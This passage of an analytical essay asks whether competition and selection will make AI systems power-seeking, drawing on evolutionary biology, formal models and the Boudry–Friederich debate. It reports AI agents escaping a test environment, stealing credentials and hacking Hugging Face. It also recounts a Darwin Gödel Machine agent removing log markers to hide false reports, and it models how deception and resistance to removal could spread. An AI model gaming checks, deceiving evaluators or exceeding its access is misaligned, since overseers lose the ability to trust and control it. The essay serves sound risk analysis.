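Competition can make power-seeking common, directly or as a by-product of capability, only if some AI systems already seek power. Premise 4 of the selection argument is that such systems are available. Strict adaptationists can take this for granted, since they expect selection to find the fittest design. Developmental biologists have long objected that organisms can't produce every variant that would benefit them. AI training also produces some kinds of system more readily than others. But people and AIs can design new systems with foresight, which genetic mutation lacks, so AI may be less constrained than organisms.

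### Variants that never arise and variants that seldom do

John Maynard Smith and colleagues gave the standard definition of a developmental constraint in 1985. Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, quotes it as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how much they can vary, that results from the way an organism develops. (A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour.)

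The definition covers variants that development can't produce at all and variants that it produces much less often than the alternatives. In the first case, selection is irrelevant, however strongly it would have favoured the variant, as Brigandt points out in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*. In the second, selection can't act on the variant until it appears. The word "constraint" suggests only a limit, but according to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, the 1985 definition also covered the tendency of development to produce certain forms, and "developmental bias" later became the more fashionable term.

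Alberch, one of Maynard Smith's co-authors, had proposed a thought experiment in 1982. If we plot every known form of some group of animals by two measurements, the points fall into clusters with empty space between them. Perhaps animals with the missing forms arose and died out, or perhaps development never produces them. To find out, we could take the animals in one cluster, let them mate at random without competing, raise their mutation rate, and see after many generations whether the gaps had filled. Alberch leaned towards thinking that most would stay empty.

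Brigandt reports that most adaptationists accepted that constraints exist but thought selection was usually stronger. Some also argued that nobody can recognise a constraint without first working out the best design. For example, a bird that picks a poor source of food when a rich one is nearby seems badly adapted, until a biologist discovers that it can't see the difference. Amundson answers that biologists who study development use the word "constraint" differently. They want to know why organisms have the forms they do, and even a perfectly adapted trait must be one that development can produce.

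For AI, the corresponding question is what training tends to produce before competition has any effect, and this is hard to answer by reasoning alone. *The logic of monsters* points out that we can't call the production of variants biased without knowing what unbiased production would look like, and that this is unclear even for organisms. Counting every possible goal as equally likely, as the theorem by Turner and colleagues in effect does, would be a poor baseline for AI because training doesn't pick goals at random.

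### How common variants beat fitter ones

How much a bias matters depends on whether the variation already exists. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* contrasts two views. On the classic view from the mid-twentieth century, a population already contains plenty of variation, so selection only has to change the proportions of existing variants, and new mutations have little influence. On a view that came with molecular biology, evolution often depends on new mutations, which selection keeps or removes one at a time, so the outcome depends partly on which mutations occur.

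Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied the second case with simulated RNA molecules, which fold into a shape that depends on their sequence. A few shapes each result from a huge number of sequences, while most result from very few, so random mutation produces some shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others. The time before a new shape first appeared in a population was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutation produced it. In some simulations where two new shapes were both fitter than the existing one, the shape that mutation produced more often was much more likely to take over, even when the other was far fitter.

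If one variant arises once in a thousand births and another once in a billion, the first will arise about a million times before the second arises once. By then the first has probably taken over.

Similar things happen outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* finds that natural RNA molecules tend to have the shapes that mutation produces most often. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* describes a hotspot, a place in the DNA that mutates unusually often. The hotspot quickly produced a trait that selection favoured, but in some environments it masked other mutations that would have been fitter.

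The bias itself can also change. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, studied the bacterium *E. coli*. About 54 per cent of its single-letter mutations are of a kind called transitions, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. They engineered strains whose mutations ranged from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent of the other kind. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that strains favouring the normally less common kind had access to a broader set of beneficial mutations, while strengthening the normal bias cut the supply of beneficial mutations by up to a factor of ten. One explanation is that earlier evolution had used up many of the beneficial mutations of the more common kind.

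None of the biologists discusses AI, but these experiments suggest two things about it. First, a power-seeking design could be much fitter than its rivals and still lose to an adequate design that training produces far more often. Second, even if one training method rarely produces power-seeking, another may produce it often, so a good record under today's methods offers only limited reassurance about later ones.

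### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to imply that selection will find the fittest design anyway. Fisher published it in 1930 and thought it was comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) states that natural selection, on its own, raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, added together. A variance can't be negative, so in this sense selection can't lower mean fitness. According to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Fisher used the theorem to justify the idea that organisms will look as if they were designed to maximise their fitness.

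The theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a simple version for offspring that are exact copies of their parents. In each generation, mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, half had a fitness of 1.2 and half 0.8. The variance is 0.04 and the mean is 1, so mean fitness rises to 1.04 after one round.

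Now suppose that redesign reduces a quarter of the fitter half's successors to the fitness of the other half. Of the next 100 deployments, 45 have a fitness of 1.2 and 55 have 0.8, so the mean falls to 0.98. Selection still raises the mean by 0.04, but redesign lowers it by 0.06.

Fisher knew that mean fitness doesn't always rise. Ten pages after the theorem he gave a formula for the total change:

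dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is mean fitness, W is the improvement from the theorem, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C is the effect of population density, where C is a constant. Grafen extends the formula to include mutation. Mutation scatters a population around the best value of a trait, which lowers mean fitness, but it also supplies the variation that lets the population follow that value when it changes.

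If mutations are large enough, a population may even abandon the highest peak of fitness. Harris illustrates this with a biological model known as "survival of the flattest". Fitness forms a hill, and mutation moves offspring a random distance from their parents in any direction. Once the population has settled on the hill, it grows in each generation by a factor of

λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

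Here f is the height of the hill, d is the number of dimensions in which organisms can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to hill width. With two dimensions, the exponent is 1. A population on a narrow peak with a height of 1.0 and a ν of 1 grows at 1.0 × 2/5.236 = 0.38. A population on a plateau half as high but ten times as wide has a ν of 0.01 and grows at 0.5 × 2/2.210 = 0.45. The plateau population therefore gains about 18 per cent on the peak population in every generation, because mutations move most offspring born on the peak off it.

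Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. But the example applies only to the biological model, because it assumes that a mutation is as likely in one direction as in the reverse. This is roughly true of DNA but not of AIs that design their successors.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

When Hendrycks published the selection argument, the economist Tyler Cowen asked in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) why it contained no formal model, given that evolutionary biology and economics use many such models. Cowen wanted a model to include two facts. People will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least for a while, and they can design contracts that give AIs an incentive to work well, as employers do with employees. Harris's main model includes something like the first fact but not the second.

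In the model, every possible AI program is a point on a tree that branches forever. Each program designs its successors, producing each possible one with a fixed probability. No path leads back to an earlier program. Harris chose a tree because an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it, and because there are so many possible programs. A terabyte of memory can hold about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing useful.

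In this model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people choose to give its descendants. They might base that amount on how well the program does its job, or on their own judgement of the program. Each program proposes its own successors, and people control only which of them to run.

A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, which is the long-run geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. In an invented example, program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown by a factor of 3 × 1⁹ = 3 and B's by 1 × 2⁹ = 512. The lineage exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A customer who compared only the two original programs would wrongly expect A's lineage to win.

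The exponent can fall from parent to descendant but never rise, because a program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants. Harris gives an example in which each program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the steps halve each time. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The fitter successor can have descendants with a fitness close to 2, but no descendant of the less fit one can exceed 1. The less fit successor's lineage may prosper for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

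Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, so there is nothing to select between and fitness can take any course, including a steady fall to zero. Harris acknowledges that it seems odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

### When selection does find the maximum

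Harris proves that mean fitness reaches the highest value available if two extra conditions both hold. First, fitness has an upper limit. Second, every program has at least a minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies.

Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 never change, and together they multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Every other program either has a fitness of 1.9 or less, or is unlocked and loses at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group. Even with a fitness of 2, such an unlocked program adds at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the rest of the population. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning applies to any level just below the maximum, so nearly the whole population ends up with a fitness close to the maximum.

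This isn't guaranteed if each program has only a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth rate then can't stay below η times the maximum, but mean fitness may go up and down forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking fails to remove unfit programs, because a new program can be so successful that it swamps all the locked copies, and many of its successors may be useless or dangerous.

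Developers already keep the weights of old models, which resembles locking. But a locked copy has to keep receiving computing power in proportion to a fixed fitness. A real model kept unchanged for five years would probably lose customers as their needs changed and better models appeared, which is the deterioration that Fisher subtracted.

The theorem also concerns the maximum *reachable* fitness, meaning the highest fitness among designs that the process can produce from its starting point. If no AI in a lineage would ever design a power-seeking successor, selection can't favour one, so the theorem assumes premise 4 instead of supporting it. If the chance of such a successor is positive but tiny, the theorem still applies, because the model allows fractions of a program and unlimited time. In a real industry with a few dozen new AI models a year, a design with a one-in-a-billion chance would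 almost certainly never appear. Schaper and Louis's simulations are a better guide to that situation.

### Capability and deception together

Harris applies the theorem to a case in which people can't tell whether an AI is good or just seems good. Fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts then rise to their maximum.

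This follows because the contributions to fitness are added together. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, total fitness can reach 11 only when both are at their limits. Programs with full capability and no deception reach 10. Equally capable programs that are also fully deceptive outgrow them by 10 per cent in every generation, so even a small reward for deception is enough for it to win out in the long run.

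The weak point is the assumption that capability and deception vary independently. If skill at deceiving evaluators made a program worse at its work, or if evaluators caught some deceivers and cut off their computing power, a program with both full capability and full deception might not exist or might not be the fittest. If the two traits tend to rise together, as with positive covariance in the breeder's equation, selection for capability could increase deception even if deception itself were not rewarded.

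Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though AIs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Harris also notes that AIs in the model can't communicate, form alliances or respond to what people do. Nor can they combine parts of different earlier systems, even though AI developers do this all the time.

### What biases variation in AI

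Training text is probably the largest source of bias. Language models first learn to continue human writing, which contains many characters who lie, resist orders and hold on to power, as well as many who do as they are told. The researchers mentioned earlier who looked for the origins of misaligned "personas" found recurring stories about villains and domination. Current models can therefore already play a power-seeking character. A motive with no counterpart in human writing may be much rarer.

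A system's architecture can rule out some forms of power-seeking. A chatbot with no tools and no memory between conversations can't accumulate money or access. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Eric Drexler's observation that many AI systems consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and leave no lasting, unified entity behind. But developers can remove these constraints. One of Boudry's readers replied that agents can now pursue goals, and that the length of the tasks they can handle has been doubling about every seven months.

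How neural networks learn also affects which variants are easy to produce. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, compare training to selection from a large initial pool of random patterns in a network's weights. Training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest, but it cannot add new variation without disturbing what the network has already learned, so new training can destroy old skills. If this account is right, it should be hard to give a trained network an elaborate new way of seeking power without disrupting the rest of what it has learned.

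Organisms have a way around this problem. Erden and Faltings describe an experiment in which biologists altered the regulation of eye development in fruit flies, causing fairly complete eye-like structures to grow on their wings. This small change switched on an existing programme of development in a new place, so the flies didn't need to evolve a second kind of eye. Emergent misalignment looks similar, though Erden and Faltings don't make the comparison. A little training on insecure code could make GPT-4o play a character it had already learned from human writing, even though so little training can't have taught it how to plan a takeover.

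Reuse adds another bias, because many developers start from the same few models or train on their outputs. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the same RNA shapes would probably be common if evolution started again, because the bias comes from how RNA folds. Four-limbed animals might not have five digits, however, because that pattern probably goes back to a path their ancestors happened to take. Likewise, different training data might remove power-seeking if AIs learn it by imitating characters in human text, but the tendency should return whatever the data if AIs seek power because it helps with most goals, as Bostrom argues.

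### Is AI deception only imitation?

Boudry thinks that talk of deceptive AI confuses these two things. In biology, deception means transmitting false information in a way that helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth doesn't understand that its wings mimic something else, but the genes for the pattern spread because the pattern fools predators. Boudry thinks a language model is different because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In his view, it merely imitates deceptive people, which makes it look deceptive, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love only looks romantic.

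Boudry was answering three scientists who had warned about evolving AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The scientists replied that deception already emerges from training and that AIs may soon use it to gain leverage over people. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, and that selection in the wild could produce real drives after millions of rounds.

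Boudry may well be right about where the behaviour comes from, but a behaviour that is already present doesn't need millions of rounds of selection to spread. Imitated deception can win customers as well as any other kind, and if it does, competition will favour the systems that imitate it best. On the behavioural selection model described earlier, this selection can begin during training if a misleading answer earns a higher reward. So the claim that a model's spread never depends on its deceptions is too strong.

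How quickly selection spreads a trait depends on how common the trait is at the start. Suppose a trait gives its bearers a 10 per cent advantage in each round of selection. If one system in 10,000 has it at first, it takes about 97 rounds to reach half the population. If one in ten has it, it takes about 23. If no system has it, selection cannot spread it.

Some readers of Boudry's essay thought that AI systems were already seeking power. They cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, stole credentials and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This is power-seeking as defined here if the agents gained access their developers had not intended, whether or not they "wanted" anything. Such cases support premise 4 for short-term, opportunistic power-seeking. They are weaker evidence that training readily produces systems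 that pursue power patiently over months, which would require many abilities to work together.

### Variation with foresight

Blind mutation is especially unlikely to produce changes that only work in combination. Suppose two mutations are each harmful alone but useful together, and each occurs once in a million births. Both will occur in the same birth only once in a trillion, and carriers of just one will tend to die out before the other arrives. A designer who understands the combination can make both changes at once. In 1967, for example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day, a change no driver could have started alone without risking a crash.

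AIs can now search this way on a large scale. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. They reached a solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 hours checking it with a computer.

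The possibility of direct design weakens the biological case against premise 4. If someone can design a power-seeking system directly, it doesn't have to evolve through a long series of small steps, each of which must be an advantage. The designer could be a careless developer, a criminal or another AI. But designers can also use foresight to avoid power-seeking, and most developers have reasons to do so.

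### Fast adaptation towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts with and without such foresight. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and the state of the environment determines which action succeeds. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds, which ensures that some members always survive.

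The environment suddenly changes, so that the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 40. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time, while the rest still choose it 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations the population needs to eliminate 99 per cent of the growth it is losing:

| How the population adapts | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
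|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection alone changes the shares of the two lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10 per cent of the gap, and passes on what it learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries out a new variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and then learns | 6.2 |

The second figure follows from the loss of growth being roughly proportional to the square of the gap. If a lineage keeps 90 per cent of the gap in each generation, the loss falls to 0.9² = 81 per cent of its previous size each time, and to about 1 per cent of its original size after 22 generations. Trying ten variants per generation and keeping the best reduces the third figure to 3.9.

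This ranking depends on how fast learning works. With these numbers, selection alone will be faster in the long run unless learning closes at least about 8 per cent of the gap per generation. The comparison also assumes that learning and search move in the right direction. The Darwinian figure is high mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare, which causes a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. By their formula, making that lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. If it were absent, learning and search would still work, but selection alone would never succeed because their model has no mutation.

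Lo and Zhao then add an error to the evaluator, so that search and learning aim at the wrong target while success still depends on the real environment. The agents approach the wrong target as fast as they would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but their real performance stays below the best possible.

They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. The developers had added markers to the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. This counts against relying too heavily on the objective tests Harris suggests, since the agent defeated an automatic check without having to fool a person.

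In Lo and Zhao's model, selection eventually corrects the error, because the lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the others. But the correction is slow if the wrong target is close to the right one. If the evaluator aims for 55 per cent instead of 60, their formula gives the better lineage an advantage of only about half a per cent per generation. It would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 of the population to half.

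This correction is good news only if the behaviour that spreads fastest is also the one people want, as Lo and Zhao assume. The selection argument concerns the opposite case, which they don't discuss. Suppose developers train their systems towards restraint, but the market rewards slightly more power-seeking than they intend. The same mathematics implies that training brings most systems to the developers' target within about ten generations, while competition undermines it over 1,800 generations, or 450 years at four new versions a year. If restraint were a greater competitive disadvantage, so that the developers' target was 45 per cent and the market still rewarded 60 per cent most, competition would need only about 200 generations, or 50 years.

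## Who does the selecting: controlled breeding and uncontrolled reproduction

Competition can weaken developers' restraint only if the AI systems that seek more power also spread faster. Premise 5 of the selection argument is that they do, in the environments that matter and despite people's efforts to stop them. The closest published criticism of this premise is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection can produce ruthless creatures. But they argue that people decide which AI systems get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and that people mostly want systems that obey.

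### Typical and marginal Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions divide populations into those that undergo selection and those that don't. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed a finer classification, which places each population in a "Darwinian space" whose axes measure how closely it resembles the standard cases of Darwinian evolution.

One axis is the fidelity of copying. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. If small changes in an organism usually make small differences to its fitness, a population can improve step by step, but if fitness rises and falls abruptly, most changes lower it. A third axis is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on accident. A fourth is reproductive specialisation, such as the division between the egg and sperm cells that start the next generation and the body cells that don't.

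In typical Darwinian populations, copying is faithful but not perfect, variation is abundant, and improvement comes in small steps. Boudry and Friederich list several marginal cases. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Empires grow at different rates but have no definite moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any variation, so selection has nothing to act on.

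Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are marginal in several ways. Developers borrow from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and a new system may be a large redesign instead of a slight modification. The most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process, first by choosing which variants to make and then by choosing which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more, because a breeder's preferences determine what sort of animal results even when the variants arose at random.

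Only this last difference bears directly on premise 5. Tangled descent and large leaps limit how much selection can build up over time, but neither shows whether the systems that spread will seek power. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporations concerned the same limit.

### The objection to Hendrycks

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. Some practised "methodical selection", with a particular result in mind, while others changed their breeds unconsciously by favouring certain animals. Darwin then moved on to nature, where nobody chooses. All three processes meet Lewontin's conditions.

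Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. In their view, he uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AIs, then concludes that they will become selfish, which follows only if selection is blind. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but they think the distinction is crucial for predicting the traits of AIs.

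In the wild, instincts for self-preservation and for getting resources nearly always help an animal to leave descendants. But people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many offspring they leave, so selection is certainly at work, but it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness.

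Biologists usually decide whether an animal is domesticated by asking who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed by themselves have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 after GPT-4, rather than GPT-4 producing it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. Developers will also try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which puts those systems at a disadvantage.

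Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and Boudry and Friederich expect that an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality. Such a system would be dangerous, but it would not be power-seeking in the sense used here as long as it did only what its users intended.

Boudry and Friederich make a second, more important concession. If AIs reproduced without human supervision and competed for many generations over computing time, money and other resources, they would expect the AIs to develop drives for dominance and self-preservation, and to resist attempts to switch them off. They therefore accept Hendrycks's conclusion under those conditions.

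They add that even feral AIs might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. But dogs became docile because breeders wanted docile dogs, and an AI that plans its successors may want something else. We therefore couldn't infer from the absence of blind selection whether those successors would seek power.

The objection defeats Hendrycks's inference from wild animals to AIs, but he has another argument in which people do all the selecting. Companies and governments adopt the most effective agents, and he expects these to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morality. An agent told only not to get caught, for example, spreads because owners like its results. To defend this argument, Hendrycks has to show that whatever buyers reward brings power-seeking with it, and the prevalence of selfishness in nature doesn't help show that.

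### Does competition make technology safer?

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has sometimes made risky technology safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and because engineering and regulation have improved. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit generated, although some critics predicted that rival providers would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly.

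Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI differs from both. First, it has far more uses, so regulators can't list its possible failures in advance as they can list the ways a reactor might lose coolant. They answer that more uses also mean more tests and more kinds of selection, and they see no reason for all these pressures to favor selfishness. Second, AI systems are opaque, even to the people who build them. But breeders knew nothing of molecular biology for thousands of years and still got much of what they wanted, despite accidents such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.

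The aviation example depends on two facts that may not carry over to AI. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and its victims are the airline's customers. If an AI quietly obtains more computing time than its users meant it to have, the customers may never find out, and they may even benefit while someone else is harmed. The nuclear example depends on strict regulation, which some analysts whom Boudry and Friederich cite think has held the industry back. Society got safer reactors but perhaps fewer of them. Hendrycks predicts that companies and countries racing to build AI will refuse that trade-off.

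So these cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but they don't show which way it will push AI. Boudry and Friederich also think selfish AIs would gain no advantage if the market's criteria were unrelated to those of blind selection. That condition isn't quite enough to rule out an advantage, because a trait that buyers ignore can still spread if it is correlated with one they want.

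### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the main reply to this reassuring view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They discuss "evolvable AI", which the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* defines as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, since these appeared even in very simple digital ecosystems such as Tierra, a world of self-copying programs.

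The distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral AI. The three scientists also accept, as the biologist Rob Brooks reports in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that evolvable AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe while people keep control as breeders do. Their disagreement with Boudry and Friederich is about whether people can keep it. Boudry answered them in a comment in the same journal, which condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

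They argue first that breeding for capability is unlike any earlier breeding. A caption from their paper, included in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains that farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at opening gates. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which the April paper describes as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

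Boudry replies with the example of chess computers, which programmers have been making stronger for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. In Boudry's view, a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence; someone has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

The chess example is good evidence about motives but poor evidence about abilities, because skill at chess would give a program no means of escaping control even if it had a motive. A chess program can't write a persuasive email or find a flaw in a computer network. Agents selected for programming and for dealing with people do acquire such means. If some of them also acquired an unwanted motive, perhaps from training text or as a by-product, they would be harder to stop than a chess program. The April paper's point therefore suggests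 that breeders will be less able to correct their mistakes with capable systems, though it doesn't show that those systems will seek power.

The comparison with farm animals also leaves out that people did breed for control. Dogs and many farm animals are tamer than their wild ancestors because tameness was useful to their owners. Developers can likewise select for both obedience and capability. How well this works depends on how the two traits are correlated and how much capability developers will give up for obedience.

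### When there are many selectors

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry next object that nobody controls the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. In the passages that Boudry quotes, they say this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

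Boudry points out that most domestication had no central programme. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs through their own choices, often without thinking about the breed, and dogs came out in many shapes and temperaments. If AI has many breeders who want different things, a single type of selfish AI seems less likely to take over. Harm may still result, as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but Boudry attributes that harm to human intentions rather than blind selection.

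This works well for traits that people choose deliberately, but less well when they make the choice without noticing the trait. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe relatively blind evolution in human culture, where people pass on superstitions and catchy tunes without much reflection. People make every copy, but nobody decided that a tune should be hard to forget. An AI could spread the same way if people recommend it because it has made them dependent on it.

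The control of reproduction and the control of selection are therefore separate matters. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people assist with each of them. Applied to AI, which the robot paper doesn't discuss, the classification gives four cases:

| | People set the criteria for success | Whatever persists and spreads succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **People make or approve each copy** | A developer tests several models and releases the best | Users pass on a chatbot persona because it has made them attached to it |
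| **Systems make their own copies** | Agents write their successors, and a test chosen by people decides which ones continue | Programs copy themselves across the internet with nobody supervising |

Boudry and Friederich are most convincing about the top left case. Everyone in this debate fears the bottom right case. The other two are harder to judge. In the top right, people could stop the process at any time, but only if they noticed what was happening.

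Selection may not need copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues from simulations that a population whose members never reproduce can still undergo Darwinian evolution, because some members last longer than others. Suppose a company has 100 agents that do different jobs, and half of them are entangled with its other software. Each year it retires 20 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 5 per cent of the entangled ones, because those are harder to remove. After five years, about 16 ordinary agents and 39 entangled ones remain, so the entangled share has risen from 50 to 70 per cent. The company copied nothing and made every decision itself, but it still ended up with mostly hard-to-remove agents, which it had never wanted.

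### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree most directly about the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite it as a sign that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry considers it an ordinary case of breeding.

The original Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, was an imaginary program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. It started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a simple program that let the model run commands and edit files. An agent's descendants inherit its tools and working methods through this program, which varies from one agent to the next, but the language model's weights stay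 the same.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, though any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, since an agent that cannot edit code could have no descendants.

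After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems in Python, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing and for handling long inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared the system with one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another that had no archive and always built on the latest agent. The full system did better than either, so it gained both from agents improving their ability to make changes and from keeping many lineages.

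Boudry is right about who sets the criteria. People designed both tests, and the agents could not alter the rules Zhang's team set for choosing parents and keeping the archive. An agent that tried to gain influence over people would have got no credit for it. But nobody approved the individual offspring. A corn breeder looks at the plants before deciding which seed to sow, whereas Zhang's team set the rules at the start and let them run. The experiment belongs in the bottom left of the table.

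That position is stable only while the test measures what its designers think it measures. The agent that hid its false reports by removing the markers from its logs met a criterion people had set, but only by interfering with the measurement. If such tricks go unnoticed, selection will favor whatever scores highly, regardless of what the breeder intended.

Some related systems leave less of the process to people. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The tests matter more in these systems because people have fewer other ways to influence the results, but this does not make the systems feral.

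Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can make little use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone can measure it. They would assess five properties of a system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist and pass to later versions, whether it can generate variation, whether some kind of selection acts on it, and what access it has to the outside world.

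The Darwin Gödel Machine meets at least the first four items on Rana and Singh's list, even though people set its tests, because they count benchmarks as a selection pressure alongside survival and the evasion of controls. The list can therefore be used to identify a system that evolves, but not to tell whether people are breeding it or it is out of control. The limits they propose are better for telling these cases apart. For example, no system should acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke every variant. An experiment confined to a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, could stay within those limits.

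### What a breeder can see

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. As AI systems become more complex, people can evaluate them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare, catastrophic failures.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. If customers then use it 100 million times, it could fail up to 30,000 times. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would almost certainly not show up in the tests, but would happen about a hundred times across those 100 million uses.

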